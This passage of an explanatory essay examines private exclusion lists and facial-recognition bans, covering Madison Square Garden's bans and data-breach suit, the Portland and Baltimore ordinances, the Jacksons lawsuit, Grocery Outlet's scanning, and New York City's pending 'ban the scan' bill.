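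These cases became known in ways few customers could repeat. Miller learned of his ban when guards stopped him, the activists learned of their file because criminals had stolen it, and the reporters got the surveillance report on Richards from inside the company or from someone who had a copy. In Britain, the people on file could have sent a subject access request, but New York does not appear to have a general equivalent.

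Even people who obtain their list entry might not learn why they were banned. An entry that reads "code of conduct" doesn't show whether staff were reacting to a threat, a shirt or a discrimination complaint. Courts therefore look at circumstantial evidence, such as how soon the ban followed the complaint, whether the company changed its explanation, and whether it let in others who had behaved the same way. Miller was told of an incident at the Garden, but the company later referred to its code of conduct, and a lawyer would ask about that difference. Evidence of timing becomes weaker the longer a list stays secret.

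A suit under the state or city law must generally be filed within three years. A person refused entry today can sue over that refusal, but may be too late to sue over earlier surveillance that they have only just discovered.

### The owner's side

The company has a respectable legal defense. Randy Mastro, who represented it in the appeal over the lawyer ban, told Am Law Litigation Daily that the case was about its right as a private venue operator to decide who can enter, which New York common law had protected for more than a century. Dolan said in a television interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that if you are being sued, you don't "have to welcome the person into your home".

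This is mostly right as a description of the law, but the comparison with a home is weaker. Dolan sells tickets to millions of strangers, and legislatures have regulated businesses that sell to the public far more than they have regulated whom people invite into their homes.

The First Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, although critics of the bans often appeal to free speech. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Supreme Court held that the producers had no First Amendment claim because running the channels did not make the non-profit part of the government. An arena is even less like a part of the government. New York's highest court had reached a similar result under the state constitution in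 *SHAD Alliance v. Smith Haven Mall* (1985), which let a shopping mall forbid leafleting.

A legislature could still protect critics by statute. Washington, D.C. bars businesses open to the public from discriminating by political affiliation, and Seattle bars them from discriminating by political ideology. Neither law would clearly protect someone wearing a "Ban Dolan" shirt, because Dolan is not a politician and disliking him is not an ideology. Seattle's law might protect an activist who wants a law against face scanning.

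A wider rule that protected criticism would need care, because fans who threaten or harass staff often criticise the owner too, and each of them could claim that the criticism was the real reason for the ban. Protecting only lawful speech away from the venue would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people also make threats online and the owner would still need to be able to act on them.

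### The data-breach suit

On 16 June 2026 Carlos Avalos, who had attended a concert at Madison Square Garden the previous September, filed a class action against the company in federal court in Manhattan over an apparent data breach. Front Office Sports' *Madison Square Garden Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Apparent Data Breach* (2026) reports an allegation that hackers reached data on up to 26 million people. The company says its customer platform has over 10 million accounts, so the 26 million figure may include duplicates or data from other systems.

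The hackers got in by tricking an employee into giving up login credentials and published the data after the company declined to pay a ransom. According to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Sued After ShinyHunters Data Leak News* (2026), Avalos says the leak contained threat assessments with "biometric-driven" information and correspondence from customers about face recognition. That description doesn't establish that anyone's face template leaked.

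Avalos made two claims, negligence and negligence per se, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *MSG Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues*. To prove negligence, he would have to show that the company owed its visitors a duty to protect their data, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure harmed him. Negligence per se relies on a breach of a statute to establish the lack of care. Harm is often the hardest part to prove in such cases, because many people whose data is leaked never lose money.

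Avalos does not need to be on an exclusion list to sue, and he does not have to prove why Madison Square Garden Entertainment listed anyone. But his claims concern only how the company stored the data. If he won, it might have to pay its visitors and improve its security, but it could still keep every name on its lists. The company said in July that plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped the vast majority of the suits over the breach. It did not say whether Avalos was one of them.

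## Bans on face scanning by businesses, from Portland to New York

Someone who claims retaliation has to prove why a business barred them. A ban on face scanning applies whatever the business's reason, so no one has to prove it. Portland, Oregon, passed the first American ban of this kind in September 2020, and New York's City Council has been considering one in 2026.

### What Portland banned

Portland's council voted unanimously on 9 September 2020 to ban face recognition by city departments and by private entities in places of public accommodation, the City of Portland announced. The ban on private entities applied from 1 January 2021. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it covers shops, restaurants and places of recreation or entertainment, but it was not yet clear whether it covers websites. It does not cover private homes or genuine private clubs.

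The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* has three exceptions. A business may use face recognition only as far as needed to comply with another law. People may use it to unlock their own phones or employer-issued devices. Social media apps may use automatic face detection. The ordinance has no exception for security or consent, so a Portland shop, unlike one in Illinois, cannot run a watchlist even if every visitor signs a release.

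The ordinance defines face recognition as a one-to-many search, so a bar that compared a customer's face only with the photo on his driving licence would probably not break it. The ordinance also bans use "in" places of public accommodation, so a chain that filmed customers in Portland and searched the footage at an office elsewhere might argue that it had complied.

Portland based the ban partly on evidence that the technology often misidentifies women and people of colour. The city described the ordinance as a safeguard "until better infrastructure and policies are in place", but set no end date.

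Under Portland's ban, anyone "injured by a material violation" can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater. They can recover legal fees only if they sent a written demand at least 30 days before suing and the business did not then offer at least as much as the court awards. A Portland business that switches off its cameras after a complaint still owes damages for the earlier days of violation, whereas a business in New York City can avoid a suit under the city's sign rule by putting up a sign after the first complaint.

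### The suit against Jacksons

Jacksons Food Stores, a convenience chain with about 33 shops in Portland, used Blue Line Technology's door system in three of them. Biometric Update's *The next battleground for facial recognition* dates the first installation to November 2018. Customers had to look at a camera before the door would unlock, and it stayed locked for people on the chain's exclusion list.

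Brian Norby and Jacqueline May sued the chain in December 2022. In Larkins Vacura Kayser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), they say they had to take off their masks and look at the camera to enter the Grand Avenue store on 5 January 2021, four days after the ban took effect. They say this also happened on later visits, and that an employee told Norby the store was using face recognition. They sought at least $10 million for everyone the chain had scanned in Portland since the ban began.

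Stein points out in *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* that the ordinance does not explain how to count the $1,000 per day when many people sue together. Suppose that the class had 1,000 customers, that Jacksons scanned each on ten different days, and that the system ran for all 700 days between the start of the ban and the lawsuit.

| Reading of "$1,000 per day" | Total damages |
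|---|---|
| One payment per day, shared by the whole class | $700,000 |
| One payment to each customer for each day the store scanned them | $10 million |
| One payment to each customer for every day the system ran | $700 million |

The plaintiffs must have been counting per customer, since a single shared payment would total only $2.1 million even if each of the three stores counted separately. The second reading seems the most sensible, because a customer who stayed home on a given day was not harmed by the cameras that day. But the court would have to work out who visited and when, which Stein thinks could make a class action harder.

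Jacksons could also argue that a customer who was let into the store was not "injured". Illinois's highest court rejected a similar argument under that state's law in *Rosenbach*, but Portland's ordinance uses a different word, and no court appears to have interpreted it. The Jacksons case moved to federal court in January 2023. No ruling or settlement in the case appears to be public, and no other suit under the ordinance does either.

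### Whether businesses obey it

Home cameras provide the clearest evidence of compliance. Amazon has said it will not offer face recognition on its Ring cameras in Portland, and similar companies have also avoided the city, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In *Friendly Faces*, a discussion on the camera maker Wyze's forum, a customer in Texas reported a message saying that Wyze's face-recognition feature was unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec.

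These companies may be more cautious than the ordinance requires, since a doorbell on a private house is not in a place of public accommodation. But a corner shop can buy the same doorbell, and the manufacturer loses little by blocking the feature across one city.

There is much less evidence about shops. The City of Portland's *Privacy protection policies* says the ban protects residents from biased technology, but gives no figures on inspections or on systems that businesses removed. The ordinance leaves enforcement to people who sue, who must first notice the scanning. Norby and May almost certainly noticed it, because a sign told them to look at the camera. A shopper under an ordinary ceiling camera would have no such clue, so the lack of other suits could mean that shops are complying or that nobody has noticed the violations.

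### Baltimore's sixteen months

Baltimore passed a ban in 2021 that was harsher in that it made a violation a crime, punishable by up to 12 months in jail, as well as subject to a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to Blank Rome's *Baltimore Bill Is Most Draconian Facial Recognition Ban Yet*. The police were exempt. The ban took effect that September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect*, 2021).

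Baltimore's ban was set to end on 31 December 2022 unless the city council voted to extend it for five years. The council took no action and the ban expired, as Hunton's *Baltimore’s Ban on Private Sector Use of Facial Recognition Technology Expires* explains.

Councilman Kristerfer Burnett later proposed new rules for businesses and the police. According to Biometric Update's *Baltimore considers bills to restrict facial recognition use by police, businesses*, two committees discussed them without voting, and he complained that there were "no legal guardrails" in either sector. Baltimore's sunset clause meant that the ban would end unless its supporters won a second vote, though such a clause can be a reasonable way to make a council review a new technology. Portland also presented its ban as a response to the current state of the technology, but that ban is still in force because ending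 it would take a vote.

### Wegmans and Grocery Outlet

The use of face recognition in grocery stores renewed demand for bans. In January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans put up signs at a Manhattan store telling customers that it would collect, store and share their "biometric identifier information", including faces, voices and eye scans, according to *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026). Wegmans has acknowledged using face recognition at some stores to prevent theft. Macy's and the supermarket chain Fairway also use it in New York City.

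The city's biometric code requires no notice beyond such a sign, so customers may not learn what evidence the store needs to put someone on its list or how long that person stays on it.

Maxwell (2026) reported in July, in *Four SF Grocery Outlet Stores Are Now Using Facial Recognition Software*, that four San Francisco branches of the discount chain Grocery Outlet use a system called SAFR Guard. Each retailer supplies information about people it suspects, and the system alerts a store when a listed person enters. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition, but the ban does not apply to shops.

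A postcard-sized sticker on the front door of Grocery Outlet's Mission District store says the store scans faces to prevent shoplifting and has a QR code that leads to more information. KQED's *Grocery Outlet Scans Your Face While You Shop* (2026) describes a visit by Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who went there to look for the sticker. It explains the reason for the scanning better than the Wegmans sign does. But its main sentence does not mention that an accusation at one retailer may follow a shopper to another, and few people will stop at a grocery store's door to read a privacy policy.

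SAFR's policy allows listings for "theft, fraud, violence, harassment, or other malicious, deceptive or unlawful conduct". The standard is reasonable suspicion, as at Facewatch. A shop could probably call a persistent complainer's behaviour harassment, and "malicious" conduct does not have to be illegal. Records on listed people last up to 12 months. The company says unmatched faces never leave the camera, and that it does not share data with government agencies and has not built a general database of the public.

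California law lets shoppers opt out of the sale or sharing of their biometric data, but only by contacting the company after it has collected the data. People who think they are on the list can ask SAFR to delete their data, but SAFR can't reasonably grant every request, because shoplifters could then remove themselves from the list by email. Hepner also objects that Grocery Outlet serves people on low incomes who may have no other affordable shop, so telling them to stay away if they dislike the cameras gives them little choice.

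### The New York City bill

Shahana Hanif, a council member from Brooklyn, introduced Int 0213 on 29 January 2026, after introducing earlier versions in 2023 and 2024. The bill would stop businesses open to the public from using biometrics, including faces, irises, voices, fingerprints and gait, to identify or verify customers. It would also ban selling the data or sharing it with third parties. The existing code bans sharing only when the business gets something in return.

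Customers could sue, with damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. The ticket-holder law gives a claim only to people Madison Square Garden turns away from concerts and plays. Under Hanif's bill, everyone it scanned could have a claim, including basketball fans and people it let in. If it knowingly scanned a million visitors, it could in theory owe $5 billion.

The bill's supporters use the slogan "ban the scan", but its terms are less simple. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026), it would ban biometric identification of customers but also require written consent before a business uses any biometric recognition technology. The consent rule may apply only to other uses of the technology, or consent may lift the ban. NYCDSA Tech Action, a technology group within the city's Democratic Socialists, interpreted the bill in its *Testimony*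 as an attempt to let people withhold consent without losing service.

Either reading has much the same effect on an exclusion list at a shop door. The shop would need a signature from every visitor, including thieves. If it also had to serve people who refused to sign, it could not require a signed release for entry, which is the obvious way around the Illinois law.

The word "customer" could weaken the New York City bill. EPIC's *NY City Council Bills 1014-23 and 1024-23 Banning Biometric Surveillance*, a privacy group's testimony on the 2023 version, warned that the bill still let stores use face recognition on suspected shoplifters, because they might not count as consumers. The 2026 summary also refers to customers. A store could argue that its system never identifies an honest customer, because it deletes every unmatched face, and that anyone it does identify came to steal. If accepted,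 that argument would keep most shop watchlists legal. The Council could rule it out by protecting anyone who enters, whether or not they intend to buy.

### A majority of sponsors but no vote

The Council's technology committee heard testimony on the bill on 2 March 2026 and put off a vote. By early August it had 26 sponsors, a majority of the Council's 51 members. On 14 August, at a rally outside Madison Square Garden, supporters announced that it had 28 sponsors and the backing of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. His consumer protection commissioner, Samuel Levine, said it was "time to ban the scan". Lane reported that the bill still needed the support of the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. Her office said only that the bill was going through the legislative process.

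A companion bill by Pierina Sanchez would further limit the sale and sharing of biometric data. In August it had neither a majority nor Levine's support.

On 12 November the Council passed a different privacy bill, a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to decide what to charge each shopper. Menin had sponsored it herself and defended it against objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each illegal transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*).

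Under the pricing ban, a store could not use a shopper's personal data to charge her more, but it could still use face recognition to enforce an exclusion list. The next day the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project praised the vote and again called on the Council to ban face recognition in places of public accommodation. In November, Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, still listed Hanif's bill as introduced, along with state bills on the same subject. The Council does not appear to have voted on Hanif's bill by December 2026.

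The pricing vote shows that if the speaker wants a privacy law, the Council will pass it even when large companies oppose it. Hanif's bill probably depends more on Menin's support than on finding a twenty-ninth sponsor.

### The retailers' case and the sponsors' case

Retailers say they need face recognition because the same people keep coming back to steal. Fairway has said that theft has "a high rate of repeat offense" and raises grocery prices for everyone. Small businesses told the bill's supporters that the technology helps prevent crime, according to ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026). Employers' and property owners' groups, including the Partnership for New York City and the Real Estate Board of New York (REBNY), also gave the Council their views.

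The argument against a ban is strongest for violence. A cashier has good reason to want a warning when a customer who assaulted them returns, and the New Zealand trial suggests that such warnings prevent some serious incidents. A ban would remove that protection. The New York retailers do not appear to have published comparable evidence.

Hanif mainly argues that people can't replace their faces after a leak. "You cannot cancel your face," she told the March hearing, as quoted in Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*. Supporters also point to the theft of Madison Square Garden's data, the false alerts at Rite Aid and Harvey Murphy's arrest. Hanif fears that immigration authorities could obtain the data and use it to find people to deport, though she acknowledged that this was theoretical.

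Systems that delete unmatched faces immediately reduce the risk of a leak, but hackers could still steal the stored data of people on the list. A ban on collecting face data would protect people from immigration enforcement better than a ban on sharing it, because a city law cannot exempt a business from a valid federal subpoena.

Supporters of the ban also said that Madison Square Garden had turned its cameras off for Taylor Swift's wedding. This suggests that the company can run an event without scanning when it wants to. Michelle Dahl of S.T.O.P. concluded that the technology was "not actually that necessary for security", but that does not follow, because a private party with a guest list poses a very different risk from a game open to anyone with a ticket.

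The company told its critics that people have always recognised each other's faces and "we just do it electronically". It ignored the difference in scale that made the ban on lawyers possible.

### Lists limited to documented crimes

Lawmakers can also allow watchlists on conditions, which is stricter than requiring a sign but looser than a ban. Mario Trujillo of EFF told KQED that California should require stores to get consent first, as Illinois does. For a list of thieves, that condition would work as a ban, as it does in Illinois.

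A compromise would let a shop scan visitors without consent but limit whom it could list. It might allow entries only for documented crimes, and require notice, an expiry date and a right of appeal. New York's sponsors are not proposing this. Most of these provisions already appear in Foodstuffs North Island's rules and in the FTC's order against Rite Aid.

If "documented" meant a conviction, the accusations would be reliable, but the list would leave out most theft because few shoplifting cases end in court. If it meant a police report, a shop could meet the test by filing one, though lying to the police is riskier than lying to a supplier. If it meant footage reviewed by someone outside the store, Byron Long would not have been put on B&M's list, because the footage showed him paying.

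A shop often cannot write to people to tell them they are on its list, because it does not know their names, as most of Rite Aid's entries showed. It could instead give them a written explanation the first time staff stop them, with the date and place of the alleged offence and an address for appeals. An appeal would need to go to someone outside the business, and the entry should be inactive until that person decides. Otherwise an innocent shopper could spend a month unable to buy food nearby. But a real thief could appeal just to get back in, so the decision would have to be quick.

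Limiting the list to violence would also reduce false alerts. If the shop in the earlier example cut its list from 1,000 names to 50, its false alerts would fall from about five a day to one every four days. If a few repeat offenders cause most of the trouble, as retailers say, a short list would give them much of the benefit.

A law that allowed face scanning only under certain conditions could permit a warning about a violent customer and forbid a list of opposing lawyers, which neither a rule requiring signs nor a total ban can do. However, it would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can tell whether a shop runs face-recognition software by looking at its computers, but has to check the accusation behind an entry to find out whether it is false or spiteful. The law would therefore need regular outside audits of entries. It also would not help people who object to the scanning itself,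 because the shop would still have to scan everyone.

### Ticket names and payment cards

A ban on face scanning would not stop a business from enforcing an exclusion list by other means. Portland's ordinance covers only searches of face images. Hanif's bill would also cover gait, one of the alternatives to faces that Schneier lists, but not number plates or signals from phones. Neither covers names or payment cards.

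An arena could identify lawyers quite effectively by checking its ticket orders against a list of them, as it could in Chicago. If it also required every guest to hold a ticket in their own account, it would catch lawyers who came on a friend's booking. Guards may have identified Frank Miller, the designer of the "Ban Dolan" shirt, when they scanned his ticket.

Names identify people less reliably than faces, because two people can share a name and a buyer can use a relative's card. An arena could check identity documents at the door, but checking a full house would be slow and annoy everyone in the queue. A ban on face scanning would therefore make an exclusion list of thousands of lawyers less effective and more expensive to enforce, but would not make the list itself illegal.

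A shop has no such substitute, because its customers walk in without giving a name. A payment card identifies them only once they pay at the till, and a loyalty card doesn't help against someone who came to steal. Number plates might work for a shop with its own car park, but not for one on a Manhattan street.

A ban on face scanning would do more to weaken a grocer's list of violent customers than an arena's list of critics, although the arena's list is much harder to justify. To protect the critics fully, a legislature would also have to limit the reasons a venue can refuse someone with a ticket.
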